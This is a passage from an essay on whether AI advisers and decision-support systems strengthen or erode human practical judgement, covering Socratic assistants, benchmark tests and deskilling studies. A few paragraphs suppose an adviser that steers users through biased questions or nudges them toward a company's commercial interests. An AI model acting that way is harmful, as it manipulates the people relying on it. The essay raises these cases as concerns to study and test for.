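The word "resource" covers two different problems. In overload, too many decisions arrive at once for anyone to attend to them all, however well rested. In depletion, earlier decisions leave a person less able to make later ones. The commander's problem is mostly overload. Delegating would help her handle a second front, but rest would not. She lacks time and attention, and nobody disputes that these are limited.

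It is less certain that making many decisions depletes people's judgement, and Wood and Rebera cite no experiments showing that it does. When dozens of laboratories repeated the standard experiments behind a similar theory about willpower, they found little or no effect. People surely judge worse after a night without sleep, but the cause may be lack of sleep rather than the number of decisions they have made. If so, a shorter shift would help a tired doctor more than software that made some of her decisions.

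Over longer periods, judgement is more like physical fitness than a store of fuel. A runner is tired after a race but may be fitter a month later, and people similarly acquire judgement by using it, if Aristotle is right about habituation. An employer who spared staff every difficult decision would keep them rested, but their judgement would get worse.

To guard against delegating too much, Wood and Rebera imagine a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 down to 0. They hold that anyone who delegated tasks should end the day close to 0. If she has plenty of judgment left, she delegated unnecessarily and should reflect on why.

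The rule is too strict for someone facing uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commander starts with 100 units. Her present tasks will use 70, and a second front would use another 60. Automating the surveillance reports saves 40 units but takes 10 to set up.

| | Needed without the software | Needed with it | Left over with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet day | 70 | 40 | 60 |
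| Second front opens | 130 | 100 | 0 |

If the day stays quiet, she ends it with 60 units left, so by Wood and Rebera's rule she delegated unnecessarily, even though she was only being careful. If she had waited for the second front to open, she would have had to choose a system and set its limits at her busiest moment. Looking at her record over several months would be fairer. The commander also has to read the meter herself, and exhausted people can be poor judges of their own exhaustion. Wood and Rebera reply that this takes honesty and courage, and that a superior should take the decision away from anyone who lacks them.

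Wood and Rebera also raise a problem for which they admit they have no sure remedy. If one system always saves the most judgement, a sensible person will always delegate that system's task first. She may then lose one narrow skill even though she delegates rarely. They mainly recommend that people reflect on how their own abilities are changing.

Their theory implies that the problem will make itself worse. A commander who stops analysing surveillance reports will gradually become a novice at it again. Since novices spend more judgement on a task than experts do, doing the work herself will take more judgement each year, and delegating it will look increasingly sensible. Her other skills may suffer too, because she relies on those reports when she decides where to send her troops.

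### An adviser that gives verdicts

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposed software that would tell people what to do according to their own moral standards. It begins with small failures to meet those standards. Someone who cares about the environment doesn't know which bin will get an empty cup to a recycling plant. A shopper who cares about animals can't tell which eggs are genuinely free range.

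Giubilini and Savulescu compare an AI moral adviser to a moral expert whom the user trusts, but who is better informed than any human being. The user would tell the adviser which values matter to her, or answer questions from which it could work them out. The adviser would then gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those values. A panel of moral experts could set limits on its advice, so that it never recommended theft, for example.

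Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves the user too passive. After she has chosen her values, she can only accept or reject what the software recommends. She doesn't have to understand how her values led to the recommendation, so her aided performance (A) would rise, but if the software stopped working, her later unaided performance (H1) might be little better than before she had it. The software would also take her values as given, even if they were what she most needed to question.

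Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that the advice will sometimes surprise her. Suppose she has told the adviser that she wants to do as much good as possible, and it recommends giving away half her income. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that she doesn't accept such a demanding principle. Philosophers call this process of adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other "reflective equilibrium". But it will happen only when the advice is surprising and important enough to make her stop and think, which advice about recycling, for example, rarely is.

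### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs and compared himself to a midwife helping them give birth to their own ideas. The user proposes a solution, the assistant examines it, and the user decides.

Suppose a head teacher plans to expel a fourteen-year-old boy for hitting a classmate, and thinks this is only fair. The table lists the six kinds of help that Lara and Deckers describe, with invented questions for her case.

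| What the assistant examines | What it might ask |
| --- | --- |
| Facts | What evidence do you have that expelling him will make the school safer? |
| Concepts | Does "fair" mean the same penalty for everyone, or what each pupil deserves? |
| Logic | Last term you kept a girl who did the same thing. What was different? |
| Plausibility | Most people would want to hear his side first. Why don't you? |
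| Her own condition | You slept four hours and haven't eaten since breakfast. Can this wait until tomorrow? |
| Carrying it out | If you go ahead, who should tell his parents, and how? |

Lara and Deckers imagine sensors that monitor her body and surroundings to address the question about her condition. These would also help with the commander's problem, since a sensor might detect exhaustion that she had missed.

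Some older teaching programs worked in a similar way. One presented the case of Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted that his doctors stop treating him. It showed interviews with him, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and periodically asked the student whether to grant his request. A general assistant of this kind was only a proposal in 2019, but *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) notes that language models have since made it possible.

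The questions about concepts and logic test what the head teacher has already said. They won't reveal that the boy has been coming to school hungry since Easter if she hasn't noticed. A question such as "What has changed for him this year?" could do more for her practical judgement, because she would have to go back and look at the boy.

Socratic questioning also has no natural end, which is a problem for the head teacher, who has to tell the boy's parents something by Friday. Rossi explains in *The Maieutic Machine* that the conversations often finished in puzzlement, which the participants regarded as progress.

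Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe (2025), in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, report that Socratic group dialogues gave participants a finer sense of what honesty or justice requires in practice. The dialogues took a lot of time and needed facilitators. Because this was a case study of people talking to one another, it is only weak evidence that software would have the same effect.

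Gabriels and Volkman (2025), in *Living well in extended reality*, make "Socratic humility" a condition of using AI assistants to teach practical wisdom in virtual and augmented reality. Both the software and its users should show it, so that no single interaction becomes an "oracle of truth" and the student still makes the judgement. A trainee who practises giving bad news to a virtual patient should therefore treat the assistant's comments as opinions to test. Even if the developer designs the software to flag uncertainty, she may otherwise accept its answers as correct.

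### Whether questions also steer

Questions can push people towards an answer too. Landes and colleagues give the example of asking someone, "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which implies that they should order the pizza. If the assistant challenges the head teacher only when she favours expelling the boy, she will soon learn that she can end the questions by deciding against it. Even neutral questions direct her attention to some facts and away from others, so the software may take over some of the noticing of what matters.

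Lara and Deckers want the assistant's algorithms to avoid favouring particular values. But they predict that it would be more persuasive than a human adviser, because people trust machines with a good record. They expect this trust to grow if the assistant's "personality" resembles the user's. They count its persuasiveness as an advantage, but it would make any hidden bias more dangerous. *AI as IA* adds that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards the company's commercial interests.

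One remedy is the system Volkman and Gabriels (2023) propose in *AI Moral Enhancement*, in which several AI interlocutors draw on different moral traditions. One might question the head teacher about her duties to the boy, and another about the effects on his classmates. When they disagreed, she would have to decide for herself. However, she could also listen only to the one that agreed with her.

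A question also gives the head teacher something to check, which a bare recommendation doesn't. When the assistant mentions the girl she chose not to expel last term, she can look up what happened and may decide that the cases differ. So questions can steer people, but they are usually easier to resist than recommendations. A developer could test the assistant for bias by trying it with some users who want to expel the boy and others who want to keep him. It should question both groups equally hard.

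### Whether users will defer

Writing in *Dianoia*, an undergraduate philosophy journal at Boston College, Yang doubts that people will defer to AI often enough to damage their judgement. Yang identifies a real gap in Eisikovits and Feldman's argument, because an advisory system takes away practice only if the user stops judging. A user who keeps comparing her view with the system's gets practice even when the system is wrong, since she has to find its mistake.

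Responsibility is one reason for people to stay involved, though it can also make deferring feel safer. Yang gives another reason, which is that errors accumulate when a complex moral decision involves several successive judgements, as it may. If a system gets each judgement right 95% of the time, it gets five in a row right only about 77% of the time, and ten in a row about 60%.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody catches one along the way. The same arithmetic applies to people, so someone who is right 90% of the time at each of five steps will get all five right only 59% of the time. This is a good reason to check a system's work at each step, but not to prefer one's own judgement to the system's.

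A person also learns little from disagreeing with the software unless she finds out whether she was right. If the loan officer wants to approve the roofer's loan but the bank follows the software and rejects it, she will never know whether he would have repaid.

Yang accepts that routine tasks may help to form judgement, and thinks children should not rely too much on decision-support systems. He trusts adults to stay engaged because their abilities are already developed. But a newly qualified nurse is an adult who is still a beginner at nursing. It would take experiments to find out how often people like her defer to the system, and neither Yang nor Eisikovits and Feldman offer any.

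### Learning from a wise friend

People who ask a wise friend for advice don't usually become worse judges, and some become much better ones. A lot depends on how they use the advice. Landes and colleagues illustrate this with two friends, Sonja and Rahij, who are thinking of going for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window. Either way she learns about the rain, but in the first case she relies on his word and in the second she sees it for herself. Landes and colleagues call the first "deference" and the second "inspiration".

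Suppose the head teacher rings a retired colleague about the boy. If the colleague says, "Don't expel him," and she obeys, she may well do the right thing, but she will probably have to ring again about the next pupil. Suppose instead he says, "Find out what happens to him at lunchtime," and she discovers that older boys have been taking his food. She will then have a better idea of where to look the next time a quiet pupil lashes out.

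Landes and colleagues draw here on the philosopher Alison Hills, who argues that people can get knowledge from an authority but have to form understanding themselves. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can deal with new cases, while someone who only knows that it is wrong may not recognise the next one. For advice to become understanding, the head teacher would have to do roughly the following:

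1. Work out the reason for the advice and check it against what she knows of the boy.
2. Explain her decision to his parents without relying on the adviser's authority.
3. Say what would have changed her mind, for example if he had planned the attack.
4. Use the same reason in a later case, and notice if it no longer applies.

She could do all this with advice from software as well as from a friend. The adviser doesn't have to be wise. In another of Landes and colleagues' examples, Sonja is a biologist, and Rahij likes to joke that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Likewise, a language model that doesn't understand a moral problem could help someone see it. But that person would have to think seriously about the model's output rather than simply obey it.

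A friend still has some advantages. If the retired colleague gives bad advice, he will probably hear about it and be more careful next time, whereas the outcome seldom reaches an AI adviser. His limited availability is another advantage. The head teacher can ring him only a few times a term, so she has to make most of her decisions alone, but she could ask a language model about every pupil, every day. Constant comment on her work might do her harm even if it came from a very wise friend.

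### Who is likely to keep judging

The optimists' arguments all depend on people continuing to form their own judgements and learning how those judgements turned out. If the commander uses software for some decisions so that she can concentrate on others, she has to make those other decisions herself and later find out which were wrong. The head teacher also needs this feedback, because answering all of the assistant's questions does not guarantee a correct judgement about the boy.

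Meeting this condition takes effort, which creates a conflict between two of the arguments. Landes and colleagues note that thinking through moral problems is draining and that people expect digital assistants to make their lives easier. A commander under attack has no attention to spare for Socratic questions. She would do better to use an assistant that questions her in training and delegate to other software in an emergency.

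The people most likely to benefit are experienced, have some control over their time and see the results of their decisions. A family doctor who treats the same patients for years may be in this position. An emergency doctor has more trouble seeing results, because most of her patients go home or to another ward and she never hears what happened. The head teacher can watch how the boy gets on if she keeps him, but if she expels him, she may never learn whether she was wrong.

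In private life, people are freer to think before they ask for advice. But they make their biggest choices, such as whether to leave a job or have a child, only a few times, and never see how the alternative would have gone. They get better feedback on smaller matters, such as how to apologise to a friend, if they write the apology themselves.

Beginners need the practice most and are the least likely to get it by themselves. A new loan officer with four minutes for each file has little reason to form her own view when the software already provides a recommendation, and she doesn't yet know which of her views to trust. She will probably need her employer to make her record a decision before she sees the recommendation, and to tell her a year later which borrowers repaid.

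## Whether a machine can do what practical judgement does

A bank that pays new loan officers to form their own views will want to know whether those views add anything to the software's output. If a system can match a wise person's decisions, the bank could let it take over without harming applicants, and the loss would fall on the officers. If it can't, displacing the officers' judgement will also make the decisions worse. Eisikovits and Feldman think systems may well match people, but they still object to displacement. Wood and Rebera think people have an ability that AI systems lack.

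Their disagreement involves three separate questions:

- **Output:** are the system's decisions as good as a wise person's?
- **Process:** does the system understand the situation, or care about the people in it?
- **Standing:** can the system answer for the decision to those it affects?

The answer can depend on whether the question is about reaching the same decision, sympathising with the person affected, or having the authority to decide. Software might have recommended the same sentence that Judge Forer gave Michael without feeling any sympathy for him, and he would still have been entitled to a sentence from a judge.

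### Weights and habits

Eisikovits and Feldman base their view on a similarity between habituation and machine learning. Someone learning to be generous weighs the particulars of a case, acts, sees how it went and weighs them slightly differently next time. A machine-learning model starts with a numerical weight for each fact, then over a great many cases produces an answer, compares it with the recorded one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In their example, a person choosing a doctor for a serious disease weighs expertise, availability and bedside manner, and revises those weights as the appointments go well or badly. They think an algorithm could approximate this well enough to replace the person's judgement. They don't think the algorithm would be virtuous, because it would hardly meet Aristotle's three conditions for virtuous action.

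But "weighing" may be the wrong word for what a wise person does. According to McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, when a situation calls for courage, the danger is "silenced". For a brave person it is then no reason to leave at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the reasons to stay. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that the roofer missed a payment in the week he changed banks may stop counting the missed payment altogether.

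The simplest kind of model can't do this. With invented weights, it might calculate

risk = 3 × (missed payments) + 2 × (months of low income),

and the roofer's missed payment would count as much as anyone else's. But suppose C is 1 if a borrower was changing banks at the time and 0 otherwise. Then

risk = 3 × (missed payments) × (1 − C) + 2 × (months of low income)

ignores the missed payment when C is 1. Neural networks can learn interactions like this from examples, without anyone writing them down. So silencing is no obstacle to matching the officer's output, as long as the bank records that he changed banks.

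The comparison with habituation is weaker for goals. Training adjusts a model's weights so that its answers get closer to those somebody has already recorded as correct, but habituation can also change what a person counts as a good result. For example, a man who starts giving to an orphanage to impress his neighbours may come to care about the orphans.

### McDowell on rules and particulars

A skill is codifiable if someone can state it as rules, or if a program can learn it as a function from recorded inputs to outputs. A skill might be codifiable in only one of these ways, and McDowell's argument is mainly about stating rules.

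McDowell starts from kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and he compares this sensitivity to perception. He argues that no set of written principles could fully capture what she thinks kindness requires. However subtle the principles, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind.

Suppose a woman plans to go to a party on a night when a friend is in trouble. She might dwell on his distress, on how much she would enjoy the party, or on a promise to the host. If she is kind, she will usually see which of these matters most that night. McDowell thinks nobody could rank such concerns in advance for every situation, so a person's idea of how to live shows largely in which facts stand out to them.

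One might object that a kind person who follows no rule can't be consistent and must be making it up each time. McDowell replies with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 continues the series correctly as far as 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008. His correct answers were the only evidence that he had grasped the rule, and they were compatible with what he wrote next. McDowell thinks people apply a rule in the same way because they share a way of living, including a sense of which things are similar. If even arithmetic depends on this, kindness can count as rational without a formula.

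*Virtues and rules* offers a different reply to such views. It argues that if certain circumstances give one person a reason to act, they would give anyone the same reason, and that this is already a rule. The two sides then disagree only about how detailed the rules are. This seems right, but a rule that mentions every detail of one situation is little help to a person deciding what to do in the next. It may be more useful to a machine, since a large neural network can store far more fine distinctions than anyone could write out.

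McDowell's description of learning also sounds more like training a model than programming one. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and explains some of the reasons, and the pupil then handles new cases without having guessed a hidden formula. But McDowell thinks this works because the pupil already shares a human nature and a way of life with the teacher. A language model learns about that way of life only from text people have written.

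A model might agree with wise people in every test and then go wrong in a new kind of case, like a pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004. McDowell's argument doesn't show that this will happen, and people also have only finite evidence about one another. He allows that knowledge of a physical mechanism could give scientific grounds for expecting someone to carry on as before. For a model, the equivalent would be to study its internal workings and test it on unusual cases.

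### The soldier in the sunshine

Wood and Rebera apply this view to war. In their example, a targeting system correctly identifies an enemy soldier who is a lawful target, but he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A soldier who came across him might see a reason to spare him, even though she hadn't been looking for one. Wood and Rebera leave open whether she would be right, since he may shoot at her friends tomorrow. They argue that the system would not take such a reason into account at all, because nobody can train it on every factor that might affect a decision to kill.

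They also argue more generally that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that cannot be codified. If these abilities could be codified, they reason, developers could have coded them into the systems and probably would have.

This inference is weak, because an ability may be missing from today's systems only because developers haven't managed to build it yet. Twenty years ago no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that none ever would. Developers may also lack a motive, since an army buying targeting software may not want a product that delays a strike when the targets are bathing.

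Developers can build a skill into a model without spelling it out. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, an early model that learned from people's moral judgements. The paper recalls that attempts to write intelligence down as logical rules proved "astonishingly difficult and brittle". Systems that learned from examples then succeeded at many of the same tasks. Wood and Rebera themselves explain that machine-learning systems form their own models of patterns in data, often without anyone knowing what those patterns are. The law contains many standards that people apply but cannot define. Courts find it hard to predict what ordinary people consider reasonable, such as how fast to drive on a busy street, and Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asks whether AI can do it.

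Even so, the example of the bathing soldier shows two limits. One comes from the system's task, since a system that sorts people into targets and non-targets cannot output "leave him alone". A general language model given a full description of the scene might well list his helplessness as a reason to hold fire.

The other limit is the description of the situation, because somebody or something has to record that he is bathing. As with the two children in intensive care, a system can't respond to a fact missing from its data. Developers can reduce this limit by adding a camera or several hours of earlier measurements, but a person on the spot may still have seen something that isn't in the data.

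### Seven elements of judgement

*Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023) divides human judgement into seven sources of knowledge and argues that most can't be transferred to AI. The last column of the table below shows which question each difference between people and machines bears on.

| Element | How people and machines differ, on their account | What the difference concerns |
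| --- | --- | --- |
| Not-knowing | A nurse stays alert to the chance that a routine case hides something serious. An automated system uses only known data and can't change its ultimate goals. | Output, if the system misses the serious case; standing, if someone has to decide whether the goals should change |
| Emotions | Feelings alert people to what matters and move them to act. Machines have none. | Process; output too, if a feeling responds to something the data omit |
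| Sensory perception | The senses take in more than anyone can put into words. Sensors record sound or temperature without making sense of it. | Output, where the nurse notices something nobody records; otherwise process |
| Lived experience | Earlier cases help a person understand a new one more richly. Machines learn from processed data. | Process |
| Intuition | A fisherman chooses a spot from the wind and tide without conscious reasoning. Machines also recognise patterns, but grasp less of the social context. | Output |
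| Theoretical knowledge (*episteme*) | People judge when a general principle applies. This kind of knowledge is AI's strength. | Output |
| Craft (*techne*) | A baker improves by baking. Machines can use recipes and manuals. | Output |

Emotions and lived experience clearly distinguish how people and machines reach decisions, but only a test could show whether the machine's decisions are worse. Differences in not-knowing and sensory perception give better grounds for expecting worse decisions from machines. However, Koutsikouri and colleagues were writing about systems with fixed goals and prepared data. A current language model can flag a case as unclear or request another fact, though researchers would have to test whether it does so at the right moments.

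One example involves both output and process. An apprentice can't read the recipe, and the baker responds in a way that gives him confidence instead of shaming him. A program could probably suggest tactful words, but the apprentice may be encouraged partly by the baker's wish to spare his feelings.

None of the seven elements is mainly about standing. Koutsikouri and colleagues come to it in their conclusion, where they argue that people should have a real part in decisions that could affect human beings, not just rubber-stamp them.

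### Tests on planners' and executives' problems

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of 25 language models on 405 planning scenarios. The models' average scores were 89.6% for remembering, 55.3% for understanding, 76.2% for applying knowledge, 81.8% for analysing and 37.9% for evaluating. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models have a "phronetic deficit", a lack of the practical wisdom that comes from experience.

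Those scores are poor evidence for that conclusion. Deng and colleagues say that the evaluation questions test phronesis most directly, but their example tests vocabulary, since it describes a city with several centres and asks for the technical name, "multiple nuclei model". Their example of an analysis question is true-or-false, so guessing would be right half the time. The type of question may therefore explain part of the difference between the two scores. Most of the models were also small, and the paper does not present its results as the best that AI can currently do. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model that Google released in 2025, scored 82.7% on the American version of the evaluation questions, though only 17.3% on the Chinese version.

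The models' written answers are more revealing. In one scenario, a requested zoning exception would have produced affordable housing but somewhat harmed the character of a neighbourhood. The answers typically listed every consideration and ended by recommending a balance between all the interests, but a planner has to recommend something more definite. Deng and colleagues attribute this weakness to training that favours balanced, uncontroversial answers, so developers might be able to correct it.

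In *EuroExec*, published in August 2026, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues tested stronger models on more open-ended work. Forty-seven experienced professionals wrote 413 business problems based on cases they knew, each with a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Two experts graded each answer without knowing where it came from. An answer counted as solving the problem if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

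| | Problems solved | Checklist met | Average quality (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts (33 problems only) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.04 |

The gap between the experts and Fable 5 is large on the checklist but small on quality. The people who wrote the human answers also wrote the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They also rewrote each problem, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model met no more than 60% of the problem's checklist. Both choices favour the humans. The graders ranked the human answer above all six models' answers in 74% of cases, which is harder to attribute to those choices, although the graders had the checklists too. The human experts were probably better at these problems, but by less than the headline figures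 suggest.

The graders also often disagreed. The correlation between two experts' quality scores for the same answer was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. So "as good as a professional" is a rather vague standard for this kind of work.

The problems were also self-contained. The people who wrote them had already picked out most of the facts that mattered, and so had done much of what Aristotle calls perceiving.

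### Tests of moral perception and legal judgement

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues come closer to testing perception in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They used AI models to generate 1,000 short moral cases, then added irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat histories. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without these distractions. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, but the meaning of those features stayed much the same. This result is more hopeful than the group's earlier one in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which compared models with professional philosophers and the general public.

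However, the new test measures stability, so a model that overlooked the same important feature both times would pass. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the plain versions. The text also contained all the relevant features, whereas a head teacher has to notice for herself that a boy looks hungry.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-5 with judges by giving it a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. A woman had been badly injured while a friend was driving, and the court had valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions, a Wyoming rule selected the law of the state where the accident happened. In others,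 a South Dakota standard selected the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which here meant the state where both friends lived.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Posner and Saran ask whether the judges were making mistakes or using their judgement. A standard leaves some room for discretion, and legal realists hold that judges depart from the formal law for moral and practical reasons, which may help the law to develop. But the experimenters also varied which of the friends seemed more deserving, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer, and this had little effect on the judges' decisions. It should have had more effect if the judges were bending the law to reach a fairer result. They may have had some other idea of fairness, but the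 experiment provides little evidence that they were exercising wisdom.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave an older model, GPT-4o, a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided. The model followed precedent, and its decisions were mostly unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students had decided much as the model did, while the judges were more willing to favour a sympathetic defendant. The difference could reflect well on the judges, since it fits Aristotle's view that grasping particulars takes experience. But a later version of the paper, *Judge AI* (2026), reports a pattern that experience doesn't easily explain: the judges upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent favoured reversing it than when precedent favoured upholding it.

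These experiments show that current models can apply the law to a fairly ordinary dispute more reliably than judges do. They don't show whether a model would recognise a case like Michael's, in which following the law leads to an injustice. To find out, researchers could mix cases where experienced judges agree that an exception is justified with cases that only look similar. A good judge would make exceptions only in the first group, while a model that always followed the rule would get that group wrong.

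### Understanding, caring and answering for a decision

A correct answer can come from poor reasoning. *PRBench* (2025) tested models on more than 1,100 expert-written tasks in finance and law, and found that the models frequently reached conclusions "through incomplete or opaque reasoning". This may not matter to a client whose problem is now solved, but it matters to anyone who has to predict how the model will do when the facts change, because an answer that is right for the wrong reason may not carry over to the next case. Even someone who cares only about output therefore has a reason to look for understanding.

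Caring is different, because people sometimes want it for its own sake. The daughter who asks for her father's forgiveness wants him to care about her, while the roofer probably doesn't mind whether the bank's software cares about him as long as it gets his winter income right.

Standing doesn't depend on the quality of the decision either. Wood and Rebera hold that a machine can take over the functions of a person's role but not the responsibility, which people can only redistribute among themselves. Deng and colleagues add that planning decisions get part of their legitimacy from public deliberation. Suppose a model drafts the same road plan a good planner would have. Residents can still reasonably want to take their objections to an official who might change her mind and who could lose her job if she ignores them. A better model wouldn't meet that demand, because the plan is already as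 good as a good planner's.

The official can answer for the plan without working everything out herself, just as councils already adopt consultants' plans and take responsibility for them. But if she approved the road without judging it, she can tell the residents only that the software recommended it. She needs practical judgement of her own to explain why the road should go down their street and what would have persuaded her to move it, even if the software's plans are as good as hers.

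## What use of AI does to people's unaided judgement

The official responsible for the road plan could probably judge one herself before her office bought planning software, but she may not be able to after relying on it for five years. Researchers have begun to test such worries by taking the tool away and measuring how well people do without it (H1 in the loan officer example). The studies with a comparison group all measure abilities narrower than practical judgement as a whole, such as spotting growths in the bowel, solving fractions and understanding code.

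### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. In most trials, AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen raise this rate.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still worked without it on some days. The study compared roughly three months before the tool was introduced with three months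 after.

| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI (H0) | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its arrival, with AI (A) | 734 | 25.3% |
| After its arrival, without AI (H1) | 648 | 22.4% |

Unaided detection of adenomas fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

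Doctors found adenomas in a larger share of patients before AI was introduced than they did afterwards, with or without its help. A trial that compared only the two later results would still favour AI, because the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in their unaided groups may already have been using it.

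The middle row also gives a reason to doubt that deskilling is the whole explanation. Across 20 earlier trials, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. With the same increase here and no other changes, the rate with AI would have been about 36%. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the tool. It could have been deskilling, if doctors had started looking less carefully even when the tool was on, or a change in the patients or the work.

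The centres' work changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 of the colonoscopies in the study after the AI tool arrived, compared with 795 before. Doctors may have been more rushed, but the study did not record how long they spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates were partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

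A longer study, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection rates. It followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, comparing similar patients whose doctors did or didn't have AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided procedures, while the others' rates did not change significantly. This is nearly the opposite of the Polish pattern, in which the best centres declined most.

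Both studies could be right. Three months might be long enough for a new tool to disrupt a doctor's routine but too short for her to adjust to it. The Polish doctors also had an unusual winter. But Okumura and colleagues' study wasn't randomised, and it compared procedures rather than comparing doctors who had the tool with doctors who never did. The high detectors might have improved even more without AI.

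Researchers also need to agree on what to measure. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial with doctors at different levels of experience, uses the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least five millimetres. Norway's national registry treats this share as a convenient stand-in for adenoma detection. But the share includes polyps that aren't adenomas and leaves out small adenomas, so it could stay level while adenoma detection, the Polish measure, fell.

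Even if AI did cause the Polish decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues think people who get used to a tool may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when AI was on. A doctor who has got into the habit of looking less carefully might drop it within a week if the hospital removed the tool permanently, but the doctors in the Polish centres never had that chance because they kept using AI.

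Taken together, these studies make deskilling in colonoscopy a reasonable worry but not an established effect.

### Giving up after ten minutes

Randomised experiments can rule out many of the alternative explanations, although so far they have been short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked without it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups got the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

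| Task | People analysed | Correct at the end (AI group / control) | Skipped at the end (AI group / control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all. But people in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the people left in the control group were probably better at fractions to begin with.

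The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The gaps were clearer in the reading experiment, which also began with a test question, at 0.42 standard deviations for both correct answers and skipping.

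Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people might give up sooner. One is that people who have just had answers in seconds may find the normal pace of thinking slow. The other is that people who haven't had to struggle with a problem never find out that they could have solved it. Neither explanation has much to do with losing a skill. Ten minutes with a chatbot can't erase what an adult learned about fractions at school, but it might make her less willing to use that knowledge.

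The experiments can't show how long this effect lasts, because participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. It might wear off within hours, or it might build up over years of daily use. Skipping a fraction problem in an online study that pays about three dollars is also weak evidence that people would give up on work that matters, especially in jobs like medicine, where a doctor can't skip a patient.

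How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, almost the same as the control group's 77%. This fits the idea that copying answers causes the harm, but people chose for themselves how to use the tool. The 12% who said they hadn't used it at all got 89% right. They can't have learned from a tool they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the groups' scores on the easy first test did not differ significantly.

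### Learning a new programming library

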